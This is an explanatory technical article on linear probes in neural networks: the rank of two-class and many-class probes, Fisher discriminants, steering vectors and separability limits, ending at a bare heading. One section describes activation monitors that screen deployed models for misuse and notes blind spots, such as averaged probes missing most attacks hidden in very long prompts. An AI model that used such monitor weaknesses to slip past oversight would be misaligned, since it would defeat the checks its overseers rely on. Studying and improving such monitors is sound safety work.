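# How many dimensions a linear probe needs: two-class and many-class separation in neural network representations

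## What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network to find out what those activations encode. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer represents the input as a list of numbers, its activations. If a weighted sum of those numbers can distinguish French sentences from German ones, or harmful requests from harmless ones, the layer encodes that distinction in a form that is easy to use.

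A yes-or-no distinction needs one weighted sum. A distinction among many classes, such as the topic of a text, can need several, depending on how the network arranges the classes.

### Weights, scores and hyperplanes

A layer of a neural network computes a list of d numbers for each input, called the input's representation or activation vector. The network's design fixes d, which is usually in the thousands for a large language model. The d numbers are coordinates, so each input corresponds to a point in d-dimensional space. A language model produces one such point at every layer for each token, which is a word or part of a word.

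To build a probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through a network whose own weights stay fixed, stores the representations from one layer, and fits a classifier to the stored points. The usual choice, which Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, take as their baseline, is logistic regression. For two classes it learns a list of d weights, w, and a constant, b, and gives a representation h the score

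w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

The probe predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Training adjusts w and b until the scores, mapped to the range from 0 to 1, match the labels as closely as possible.

An invented example with d = 3 is small enough to check by hand. Twelve texts fall into three topics:

| Topic | Representations of its four texts | Class mean |
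|---|---|---|
| Sport | (5, 2, 6), (5, 0, 4), (3, 2, 0), (3, 0, 2) | (4, 1, 3) |
| Cooking | (2, 5, 6), (2, 3, 4), (0, 5, 0), (0, 3, 2) | (1, 4, 3) |
| Law | (2, 2, 6), (2, 0, 4), (0, 2, 0), (0, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 3) |

A probe with weights (1, −1, 0) and a constant of 0 separates sport from cooking without mistakes. The sport texts score 3, 5, 1 and 3, and the cooking texts score −3, −1, −5 and −3. The points that score zero, those with h₁ = h₂, form a plane between the two groups. In d dimensions the boundary is a hyperplane, a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions that cuts the space in two. The weight vector is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and changing the constant shifts the hyperplane without tilting it.

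The class mean in the last column is the average of a topic's four representations. Covariance describes how much each number varies around that average and which numbers vary together. In this example, the covariance is the same in all three classes. The first and second numbers each have a variance of 1, the third has a variance of 5, and the first and third have a covariance of 2, meaning that the third tends to be high when the first is. The covariance matrix has rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 5).

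### Projecting onto a direction, and away from it

A direction is a vector of length one. Projecting a representation onto it means summing the representation's entries, weighted by the direction's entries. The result is a single number that measures how far the representation lies along that direction. For the sport–cooking probe, the direction is (1, −1, 0) divided by √2, and the text at (5, 2, 6) projects to 3/√2, or about 2.1. A two-class linear probe uses only this number, so two texts whose representations differ only at right angles to the direction get the same score, however far apart they are.

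Projecting onto a subspace works the same way, but with several directions at once. For example, projecting (5, 2, 6) onto the plane of the first two coordinates gives (5, 2).

Projecting *away* from a direction subtracts the part of the representation that lies along that direction and keeps the rest. Taking (1, −1, 0) out of (5, 2, 6) means subtracting 1.5 times that vector, which gives (3.5, 3.5, 6). The cooking text at (2, 5, 6) lands on the same point. The two texts in each of the other three pairs also end up at the same point as each other, so no classifier can tell sport from cooking after this subtraction.

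The score 10h₁ + 10h₂ − 3h₃ still separates law from the merged pair, with every sport and cooking text at 24 or above and every law text at 22 or below. h₃ takes the same four values in every topic, so it cannot distinguish the topics on its own. Without it, though, the groups overlap, because h₁ + h₂ reaches 4 for one law text and only 3 for one sport text. Since h₃ rises and falls with h₁, subtracting some of it cancels part of the spread within each class. The class means alone therefore do not determine the best direction.

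### More than two classes

A probe for K classes has K rows of weights and K constants, so it gives each representation K scores. Argmax picks the class with the highest score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers.

A probe for the three topics can use the rows (2, −1, 0) for sport, (−1, 2, 0) for cooking and (−1, −1, 0) for law, with constants of 0, 0 and 7. The sport text at (3, 2, 0) then scores 4, 1 and 2. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 7.4, so softmax gives sport 84.4%, cooking 4.2% and law 11.4%, and argmax selects sport. The probe also classifies the other eleven texts correctly.

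A three-class linear probe on a three-dimensional representation has three rows of weights. If the first two rows point in independent directions and the third is minus their sum, the weight matrix has rank 2, because rank is the number of independent directions among the rows. The probe's output then depends only on the part of the representation that lies in the plane spanned by those rows. A linear classifier for K classes never needs a rank above K − 1, and a smaller rank is often enough.

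### From thermometers to monitors

Alain and Bengio (2016) gave the method its name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a softmax classifier of the kind just described to each layer of image-recognition networks and prevented the probes from influencing the networks. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. A bad score therefore reflects the representation and the data more than bad luck in training.

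Their main result came from ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The probes' error fell almost without interruption from 99% at the pixels to 31% at the last block of layers. The probes read one average per channel, so the number of dimensions also grew with depth, from 3 at the pixels to 2,048 at the end. That growth doesn't fully explain the drop in error, because the error still fell from 77% to 51% across the six blocks that all had 1,024 channels.

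A linear probe measures linear separability, the extent to which flat boundaries can divide the classes. This can improve from one layer to the next, even though each layer computes its numbers from the layer before and so cannot contain more information about the photograph. Alain and Bengio explained this by distinguishing the information a representation contains from how easily it can be used. The raw computer code of a lion photograph contains at least as much information as the picture, but a person can recognize the lion much more easily from the picture. A poor probe score therefore does not show that the information is missing.

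A good probe score also does not show that the network learned the distinction. In an untrained network for handwritten digits, the probes' error dropped from 8% to 2% as the data passed through the random layers.

By 2026 AI companies were also using probes to monitor deployed models for misuse. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes text monitors from activation monitors. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. An activation monitor is a lightweight classifier that takes the first model's activations as input while it generates. Activation monitors are attractive because they need little extra compute, since the model computes the activations anyway.

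Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger check. The whole system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor. The probe can tolerate false alarms because a flagged exchange is checked again rather than refused, according to the accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). OpenAI used a similar design for two of its models, Sol and Terra. When activation classifiers detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer while a separate check runs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The company trains new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models. It then built on the same safeguards for its next model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

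Some monitors of this kind are nonlinear. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compares many designs for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The plain linear probe in the paper scores every token and averages the scores, which is equivalent to scoring the average representation, so it still measures only one direction. Its weighted error was 6.18%, compared with 2.64% for the nonlinear probe that was selected and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text monitor, which requires far more compute.

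The linear probe did worst on very long prompts, where it missed 99% of attacks. Averaging seems to have caused this more than linearity did, because a short harmful request hardly changes the mean over several hundred thousand tokens. When Kramár and colleagues replaced the overall average of the linear scores with the maximum of a running average, the miss rate on long prompts fell to under 2%, but false alarms on long harmless prompts rose from 0.5% to almost 14%.

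Alfano and colleagues used a monitor that departs further from the linear form. It passes the activations through a nonlinear layer and then a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from token to token. Removing the nonlinear layer, the memory and the rescaling of the inputs would leave a linear probe. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the monitor caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test set, while a text monitor caught 72.7%.

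### Three meanings of "how many dimensions"

These monitors all use a high-dimensional representation to answer a yes-or-no question. Asking how many of those dimensions the answer involves can mean any of three things.

One meaning is the number of dimensions the classifier uses. This is the rank of its weights, so anyone who has the weights can compute it. Every two-class linear probe uses one dimension, whatever the data look like, and the three-topic probe above uses two.

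Another question is how many dimensions of the data carry information about the label. In the table, the first number alone separates sport from cooking, since it is at least 3 for sport and at most 2 for cooking. The second number alone also separates them, but it is higher for cooking. If a researcher trains a probe on the first number, projects out that direction and repeats the process, the second probe will succeed and the third will fail, giving a count of two dimensions. If the first probe uses the direction (1, −1, 0) instead, the second will fail, giving a count of one. Both procedures are correct and use the same twelve points, so a count of this kind means little unless its author explains how it was made. The count also covers only information that weighted sums can pick up.

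The last meaning is the number of dimensions someone must remove before the label is no longer predictable. The usual standard is linear erasure, under which no linear classifier does better than a constant guess. Removing the single direction (1, −1, 0) is enough to erase the distinction between sport and cooking. Erasing the distinctions among all three topics requires removing two dimensions, such as the first two numbers, which leaves only the third.

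The three answers can coincide but need not, which matters to engineers who reuse a probe's direction for other purposes. *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a forum post, describes a common practice of taking one direction from a model's activations and using it to detect a behaviour, to steer the model against it, and to project it out. The post argues that it is wrong in practice to assume that one direction serves all three purposes. In the table, for example, the first number detects sport without error, but someone who deletes it can still tell sport from cooking without error from the second.

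## Two classes: why one direction is enough for a linear classifier

A two-class linear probe uses only one direction, however the data are distributed. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the projection onto one direction keeps all the information the representation has about the label, so even a nonlinear classifier cannot do better than a linear one using that direction.

### Two rows of weights, one difference

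A softmax probe has a row of weights for each class, so with two classes it seems to need two directions. Call the rows w₁ and w₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. The probability of class 1 for a representation h is

P(1 | h) = e^(w₁·h + b₁) / [e^(w₁·h + b₁) + e^(w₂·h + b₂)].

Dividing the numerator and the denominator by e^(w₁·h + b₁) gives

P(1 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = (w₁ − w₂)·h + (b₁ − b₂).

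This is logistic regression with the single weight vector w₁ − w₂. *Softmax regression*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, gives this identity and the corollary that adding the same vector to both rows changes no prediction, so neither row can be interpreted on its own.

The three-topic probe in the previous section had the rows (2, −1, 0) for sport and (−1, 2, 0) for cooking. Their difference is (3, −3, 0), which is three times the weight vector of the sport–cooking probe. The sport text at (3, 2, 0) scored 4 for sport and 1 for cooking, so z = 4 − 1 = 3, and the probability of sport, excluding law, is 95.3%.

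Support vector machines and perceptrons fit their weights by other rules, but they also produce one weight vector and one constant. The training method can change which direction the probe uses but not the number of directions.

### When one number carries all the information

The softmax identity describes the probe, and the data could still contain information that no weighted sum captures. For one standard model of the data, they do not. Suppose that class 1 is Gaussian with mean m₁, that class 0 is Gaussian with mean m₀, and that both have the covariance matrix S. The log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the probability of class 1 divided by the probability of class 0, are then

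−½(x − m₁)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m₁) + ½(x − m₀)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m₀) + log(π₁/π₀),

where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of the two classes. Multiplying out the brackets produces the term xᵀS⁻¹x twice, with opposite signs, so it cancels. What remains is

(m₁ − m₀)ᵀS⁻¹x + a constant.

The probability that an input belongs to class 1 depends only on the projection of its representation x onto the Fisher direction, S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀).

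The statistician Ronald Fisher arrived at this direction in 1936 without assuming Gaussian classes. He looked for the weights w that maximise the squared distance between the projected means, relative to the variance within the classes:

(w·(m₁ − m₀))² / wᵀSw.

Substituting u = S^(1/2)w turns the denominator into the squared length of u, and the numerator into the squared dot product of u with S^(−1/2)(m₁ − m₀). The ratio is largest when these two vectors are parallel, which makes w proportional to S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀).

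For sport against cooking, the difference of means is (3, −3, 0) and the Fisher direction is proportional to (5, −1, −2). The third number gets a weight of −2 even though its mean is the same in both classes. Fisher's ratio is 18 along the difference of means and 54 along the Fisher direction.

Meilă (2026), in *Linear regression and classification. Loss functions*, also derives the log-odds for classes with different covariances. The terms in x squared no longer cancel, so the log-odds include the quadratic term −½xᵀ(S₁⁻¹ − S₀⁻¹)x and the best boundary is generally curved. If S₁⁻¹ − S₀⁻¹ has rank r, the log-odds can depend on up to r + 1 projections of x, but a linear probe uses only one. A later section discusses labels for which no single direction separates the classes.

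### How correlation moves the best direction

A two-dimensional example shows how much the choice of direction can matter. Two equally common Gaussian classes have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The difference of means points along the first coordinate, since the second averages zero in both classes. The Fisher direction is proportional to (1, −0.8).

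| Weights | Distance between projected means | Standard deviation within each class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), difference of means | 2 | 1 | 84.1% |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| (1, −0.8), Fisher | 2 | 0.6 | 95.2% |
| (1, −1.6) | 2 | 1 | 84.1% |

The second coordinate is useless alone, but subtracting 0.8 times its value from the first cancels part of the noise in the first, as the third number does in the three-topic example. This reduces the variance from 1 to 0.36 while the means stay two units apart, so the error rate falls from about 16% to about 5%.

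A large weight therefore does not show that the classes differ in that coordinate. The same problem arises in decoding brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues distinguish a decoder's weights from the pattern that a signal leaves in the data (*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*). In the Gaussian model, multiplying the Fisher weights by S recovers the pattern, which is m₁ − m₀. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) similarly shows that a pattern-based concept vector in a neural network reduces to the difference of means when the labels are two-valued.

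The correction also requires estimating the covariance matrix S, which has about 8.4 million separate entries for 4,096 dimensions. Kobak warns in *Linear discriminant analysis* that the factor S⁻¹ can overfit badly unless the examples far outnumber the dimensions. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the diagonal of S before inverting it. As that constant grows, the result moves from the Fisher direction back towards the difference of means.

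### Enough, but not unique

More than one direction can separate the same two classes. In the table above, (1, 0) and (1, −1.6) are 58 degrees apart and equally accurate, and every direction between them does better than both. When a direction separates the training examples perfectly, infinitely many others do too, as Meilă notes, because a small enough tilt leaves every point on its own side of the boundary. These directions can also be far apart. In the three-topic example, the first and second numbers each separate sport from cooking, and their directions are perpendicular.

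The direction a researcher gets depends on the method. The difference of means uses only the class averages, and the Fisher direction also uses the covariance. Logistic regression makes no assumption about how the representations are distributed (Penn State, *Connection between LDA and logistic regression*) and fits the labels directly. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proves that logistic regression finds the Fisher direction if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and the data are unlimited. On a finite dataset that a hyperplane can separate perfectly, unregularised logistic regression instead approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which depends on the few examples nearest to it.

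*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared all three methods on language models that receive contradictory instructions. For example, the system prompt, which normally comes from the developer, might require JSON while the user asks for plain English. The study used 41 such conflicts, each with a program that checks which instruction the model followed. The probes had to predict this from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

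The results below are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Each is the best over all layers, and for two of the models the best readings did not all come from the last token of the prompt. The last column gives the score of a classifier that was given only which conflict the prompt contained, how the prompt was worded and which side made which demand.

| Model | Difference of means | Fisher | Logistic regression | Prompt features only |
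|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The directions differed widely. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, its absolute value averaged 0.02 between the difference of means and the Fisher direction, 0.07 between the difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.30 between the Fisher direction and logistic regression. Two random directions in that model's 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.01. The results were similar for the other two models.

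The three probes have different boundaries and different accuracies, although Balp-Straffon and colleagues call them "classification-equivalent" and describe their directions as three normals to the same hyperplane. A hyperplane has only one perpendicular direction, so three directions mean three boundaries. The difference of means did no better than the prompt features on two of the models and barely better on the third. Fisher and logistic regression give firmer evidence that more than one direction can separate the classes, because both beat the prompt features by 9 points or more and their directions are clearly different.

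Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise. The Fisher direction is the difference of means multiplied by S⁻¹, which can lower the cosine to 0.02 only if the largest variance in S is thousands of times the smallest. Estimating S from few examples per dimension can easily produce a ratio that large, because the smallest estimated variances then fall close to zero. The logistic probes had 5,000 examples for 4,096 dimensions.

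Different methods can also find nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic regression with the difference of means for compassion and honesty in a Llama and a Qwen model. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.94 or higher in three of the four cases and 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more.

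### A "full" probe is also one direction

Overlooking the softmax identity can lead to a comparison whose result is guaranteed. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested whether a single direction in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, separates reasoning problems from factual recall questions. The dataset had 200 of each, with matched length distributions. Nabi scored held-out examples by projecting them onto the difference between the class means, by projecting them onto the weight vector of a logistic probe, and with what the paper calls the full 1,024-dimensional probe. All three methods reached 99.75% accuracy and an AUROC of 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a random example of one class scores higher than a random example of the other.

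Nabi concludes that the remaining 1,023 dimensions add essentially nothing. According to the paper, if the network encoded the distinction along several directions, such as length, topic and format, the full probe should have combined them and beaten any single projection.

A logistic probe computes a weighted sum of features, which is a projection onto one direction. The full probe therefore can't be more accurate than the best single projection, though it can be more accurate than any single feature. Suppose that length, topic and format each separate the classes with 84% accuracy and that their noise is independent and Gaussian. A probe that weights them equally reaches about 96% using only the direction (1, 1, 1).

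Two of Nabi's three methods, the probe and projection onto its weight vector, must give the same AUROC because they rank the examples identically and AUROC depends only on the ranking. The third method, the difference of means, is distinct, and its success shows that the class averages alone were enough to find a good direction. A researcher could test whether other directions also carry the label by trying a nonlinear classifier, or by projecting out the first direction and training again. The labels were also easy to predict from the wording, since a classifier using only word statistics reached 96%.

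In the study's other experiment, Nabi repeated the measurements on a public version of the model after further training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. A new probe still reached an AUROC of 1.00, but the difference-of-means direction had changed, and the average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.45. The old direction might still work on the new model, since even perpendicular directions can separate the same classes, but anyone who reuses a direction after further training should test it again.

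### Steering along a probe's direction

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it generates text, to change its behaviour. To work, it has to move the activations in a way that affects the later layers. A probe's weight vector may not do this, because a classifier can use any coordinate that helps to cancel noise.

In the correlated-Gaussian example, adding the difference of means, (2, 0), to every point of the class centred on (−1, 0) reproduces the other class exactly. A step along the Fisher direction that raises the average score by the same amount moves the centre from (−1, 0) to about (0.22, −0.98). The moved centre has the same probe score as the other class's centre, but its first coordinate has covered only 61% of the gap between the class means, and its second has moved by almost a full unit even though the means are equal in that coordinate.

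Marks and Tegmark found that two directions can classify about equally well but differ in how strongly they steer a language model. They trained probes on true and false statements about cities, then used the probe directions to steer the models' judgements of Spanish–English translations. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, despite similar classification accuracy. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. Part of the gap may come from the vectors' lengths. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement would give the same output from its own probe as the average true statement. This makes the logistic vector shorter than the difference of means whenever the two point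 in different directions.

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) rules out that explanation for another task by giving all the vectors the same length. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B distinguished code headings from reasoning headings with an AUROC of 1.000, against 0.945 for the difference of means. But the probe's direction was far less effective at suppressing tool use, which averaged 1.235 with the probe's direction and 0.235 with the difference of means. Accuracy on the maths problems was 69.5% with both.

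Balp-Straffon and colleagues saw the same reversal when they tried to make Llama-3.1-8B obey the system prompt. Before steering, the model obeyed it in 13.2% of its intelligible answers on a subset of four conflicts. The Fisher direction separated the classes best at the chosen layer, but steering along it raised that share only to 15.6% and produced refusals and repetition. Steering along the average of four logistic directions, one per conflict, raised it to 53.0%. They did not test steering with the difference of means, and they report steering results for only one model.

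Steering along the difference of means does not always work either. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used it to steer Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of questions about behaviour and personality. Depending on the dataset, between 3% and 50% of the answers moved the wrong way. Steering worked better where the two classes overlapped less along the difference of means.

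On the datasets where steering worked badly, the classes overlapped along that line but were completely separated along the Fisher direction. This separation is weak evidence for a hidden, cleaner representation of the behaviour, because Braun computed the Fisher direction from 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions and then projected the same activations onto it. With fewer points than dimensions, a hyperplane can almost always separate two classes, even if the labels are random.

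*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also reports that, across several model families, separation predicts how well steering works, but the evidence is correlational. An engineer can use separation along the intended steering vector to screen candidates, but still has to measure the behaviour itself.

Successful steering, like successful classification, does not identify a unique direction. Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors worked about equally well on average. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that, for five traits in two models, many geometrically distinct vectors had the same effect on behaviour. A vector that reliably changes a model's behaviour is useful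 for controlling it, but its success does not establish that the model represents the concept along that vector.

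## K classes: where K − 1 dimensions come from

A softmax probe for two classes has two rows of weights, but only the difference between them affects its predictions. With K classes, the predictions depend only on the K − 1 differences between one row and each of the others, so a linear probe never needs more than K − 1 dimensions. The number of directions that help to tell the classes apart can be much smaller, depending on how the class means are arranged. For example, three class means span two dimensions if they form a triangle, but only one if they lie on a line.

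### Softmax ignores what the rows share

Adding the same vector v to every row of a softmax probe adds v·h to every class's score. This multiplies each exponential by e^(v·h), which cancels when softmax divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities and the predicted class stay the same.

A researcher can therefore subtract the last row from every row without changing any prediction. The last row becomes zero, and K − 1 rows remain. In the three-topic probe, subtracting the law row, (−1, −1, 0), leaves (3, 0, 0) for sport and (0, 3, 0) for cooking. The probe uses only the first two of the representation's three numbers.

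The boundary between any two classes is perpendicular to the difference of their weight rows. Ten classes have 45 such differences, but each one, w_j − w_l, equals (w_j − w₁₀) − (w_l − w₁₀), so all 45 can be built from the nine differences that involve w₁₀. A probe also can't use more than the d dimensions of the representation. In ResNet-50, which has 1,000 classes, a probe can use at most 999 of the 2,048 dimensions at the last block and at most 3 at the pixels.

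The rank of the raw weight matrix can be one higher than the number of dimensions the probe needs. Adding (0, 0, 1) to all three topic rows gives (2, −1, 1), (−1, 2, 1) and (−1, −1, 1). These rows have rank 3, but the probe's predictions don't change.

Plain gradient training does not remove a shared component of this kind. In the University of Edinburgh course notes, an example x changes the row for class k by a multiple of (y_k − f_k)x, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and f_k is the probability the probe gives class k. The y values and the f values each sum to 1, so the K updates sum to zero and the sum of the rows keeps its initial value. A penalty on the squared weights shrinks this sum to zero. Probes trained without this penalty need the average row subtracted before the rank is computed.

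The cancellation only works when scores are compared with each other. With K separate yes-or-no probes, each with its own threshold, adding the same vector to every row changes the answers, and the probes can use K independent directions.

### The between-class scatter matrix

The data have a similar ceiling. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance S, the log-odds of class j against class K are

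(m_j − m_K)ᵀS⁻¹x + a constant,

exactly as for two classes. There are K − 1 such expressions, so K − 1 projections of x contain everything that the representation can reveal about the label.

Multi-class discriminant analysis finds these directions without assuming Gaussian classes. The statistician C. R. Rao extended Fisher's two-class method to several classes in 1948. Ghojogh, Karray and Crowley (2019), in *Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis*, set out the modern version, which compares two matrices. The between-class scatter matrix describes how far the class means m_k lie from the overall mean m:

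S_B = Σ_k (m_k − m)(m_k − m)ᵀ.

The within-class scatter matrix describes how far the examples lie from the mean of their own class:

S_W = Σ_k Σ_(i in class k) (x_i − m_k)(x_i − m_k)ᵀ.

A good direction u has a large ratio uᵀS_B u / uᵀS_W u. Setting the derivative of this ratio to zero gives the generalised eigenvalue problem

S_B u = λ S_W u,

and λ turns out to be the ratio itself. A direction with λ = 0 is useless for this purpose, because all the class means coincide along it.

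The number of directions with λ above zero is the rank of S_B. Multiplying S_B by any vector gives a weighted sum of the K deviations m_k − m, so the rank is at most the number of linearly independent deviations. Because m is the average of all the examples, the deviations sum to zero when weighted by class size, so at most K − 1 of them are linearly independent. Ghojogh and colleagues give the full limit as the smallest of d, K − 1 and n − 1, where n is the number of examples.

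For the three topics, the overall mean is (2, 2, 3), and the class means deviate from it by (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). Averaging over the classes instead of summing gives a between-class matrix with rows (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Multiplying this matrix on the left by the inverse of the within-class covariance from the first section gives a matrix with eigenvalues 10.58, 1.42 and 0. The two useful directions are the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, which are proportional to (1, −0.12, −0.4) and (1, 1.72, −0.4).

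As with two classes, both directions use the third number to cancel noise in the first. Discriminant analysis therefore selects a plane that is tilted relative to the one containing the class means but still has two dimensions.

Some directions can separate the classes much more than others. Fisher's 1936 paper describes three species of iris by four measurements of each flower. *Simultaneous model-based clustering and visualization in the Fisher discriminative subspace* (2011) explains that the discriminative subspace has at most K − 1 dimensions, which is two for the irises. On the 150 flowers, the eigenvalues for these two directions are about 32.2 and 0.29, so the three species lie almost on a line and the second direction adds little separation.

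The rank of the estimated S_B is not much use for real data, because sampling noise pushes the estimated class means off any line or plane. With enough dimensions, the rank is nearly always K − 1, whatever the true arrangement of the means. The spurious eigenvalues can also be large, roughly d/N for d dimensions and N examples in total, even when the within-class covariance is known exactly. With 4,096 dimensions and three classes of 1,000 examples each, they are about 1.4, as large as the real second eigenvalue in the three-topic example. A researcher can guard against this by finding the directions on one half of the data and measuring the spread of the class means along them on the other half.

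### A triangle and a line

The K class means span at most K − 1 dimensions, and they can span fewer. In the three-topic example, the number drops from two to one if the mean of the four law texts moves to (2.5, 2.5, 3), halfway between the sport and cooking means, and their spread stays the same.

| Mean of the law texts | Arrangement of the three means | Eigenvalues above zero | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
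| (1, 1, 3) | Triangle | 10.58 and 1.42 | 2 |
| (2.5, 2.5, 3) | Line | 9 | 1 |

After the move, the only useful direction is proportional to (5, −1, −2), the Fisher direction for sport against cooking. Along this direction, the cooking texts score between −7 and −1, the law texts between 2 and 8, and the sport texts between 11 and 17. Two thresholds on this score now separate all twelve texts by class, and a three-class softmax probe can produce the same thresholds from one direction.

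Both rows of the table have three classes, so the number of classes cannot explain the difference. More classes could lie on the line without adding a dimension, as might happen with one-to-five star ratings or age groups, but a fourth topic off the line would add one.

On the line, law lies between the other two topics, so no single threshold separates it from both, whereas one hyperplane did in the original triangle.

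### What needs all K − 1 dimensions

Equal distances between all the classes require the full K − 1. Suppose that every two class means are a distance a apart, and let p₁, …, p_(K−1) be the vectors from the last mean to each of the others. Each has length a, and any two of them form a 60-degree angle, so their dot product is a²/2. A weighted sum of these vectors with weights c_k then has the squared length

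(a²/2) [Σ c_k² + (Σ c_k)²].

This is zero only if every c_k is zero, so the K − 1 vectors are linearly independent. A plane can contain at most three mutually equidistant points, and three-dimensional space at most four, which form the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A representation with 4,096 dimensions can contain at most 4,097.

When Gaussian classes share a covariance and are equally common, how easily a probe confuses two of them depends only on the distance between their means relative to the spread within the classes. If every pair is equally easy to confuse, the K means must all be the same distance apart by this measure, which requires K − 1 dimensions.

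All K − 1 dimensions are also necessary if, for each way of splitting the K classes into two groups, some hyperplane has to separate the groups, such as sport and cooking from law. There are 2^(K−1) − 1 such splits, which is 3 for three classes, 7 for four and 511 for ten.

The proof uses a theorem that Johann Radon published in 1921. Suppose that the K class means p₁, …, p_K span only r dimensions, with r at most K − 2. Look for multipliers a₁, …, a_K, not all zero, that satisfy

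Σ a_k p_k = 0 and Σ a_k = 0.

The first condition gives r equations, one per coordinate, and the second adds one more. There are then at most K − 1 equations for K unknowns, so a nonzero solution exists. Group A contains the classes with positive multipliers, and group B contains the rest. Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by the sum of the positive multipliers gives a point that is a weighted average of the means in A and also a weighted average of the means in B.

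If a hyperplane separated the groups, every mean in A would have a positive score and every mean in B a negative one. The score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores, so the shared point's score would be both positive and negative. This is impossible, so no hyperplane separates the groups. No hyperplane separates the individual examples either, because one that did would also separate the means.

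The converse holds for the class means. If K means span K − 1 dimensions, the equations w·p_k + b = y_k have a solution for any choice of targets y_k, including +1 for one group of classes and −1 for the rest. To separate real examples, the spread within each class must also be small enough that its examples stay on the same side of the boundary as their mean.

Four classes of text show the difference. The first coordinate is 1 for French and −1 for English, and the second is 1 for formal and −1 for informal. The class means form a square: formal French at (1, 1), informal French at (1, −1), informal English at (−1, −1) and formal English at (−1, 1). Multipliers of 1, −1, 1 and −1, in that order, satisfy both of Radon's conditions. The shared point is the centre of the square, where the diagonals cross.

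Adding the product of the two coordinates as a third coordinate turns the corners of the square into the vertices of a regular tetrahedron: (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1). Each pair of vertices is √8 apart.

| Regrouping | Number of ways | Square | Tetrahedron |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class against the other three | 4 | Separable | Separable |
| Two neighbouring corners of the square against the other two | 2 | Separable | Separable |
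| One diagonal of the square against the other | 1 | Not separable | Separable |

The regrouping that fails on the square puts formal French with informal English and informal French with formal English. This is the exclusive-or of the two attributes, and a hyperplane can classify at most three of the square's four corners correctly. On the tetrahedron, the sign of the third coordinate separates the two groups.

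A four-class probe would classify the square without error by using each corner as the weight row for its class. Perfect four-class accuracy therefore does not show that a linear probe could learn every yes-or-no question about those classes.

How much a smaller space gives up follows from a counting formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965. If K points lie in r dimensions and no r + 1 of them share a hyperplane, the number of regroupings that one hyperplane can separate is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(K − 1, i) for i from 1 to r. For ten classes this gives:

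| Dimensions that the ten means span | Separable regroupings, out of 511 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 129 |
| 5 | 381 |
| 8 | 510 |
| 9 | 511 |

Going from nine dimensions to eight loses only one of the 511 regroupings, so requiring all of them is much stricter than requiring nearly all. A researcher who cares about a few particular regroupings can check those directly.

### Ten attributes, 1,024 classes

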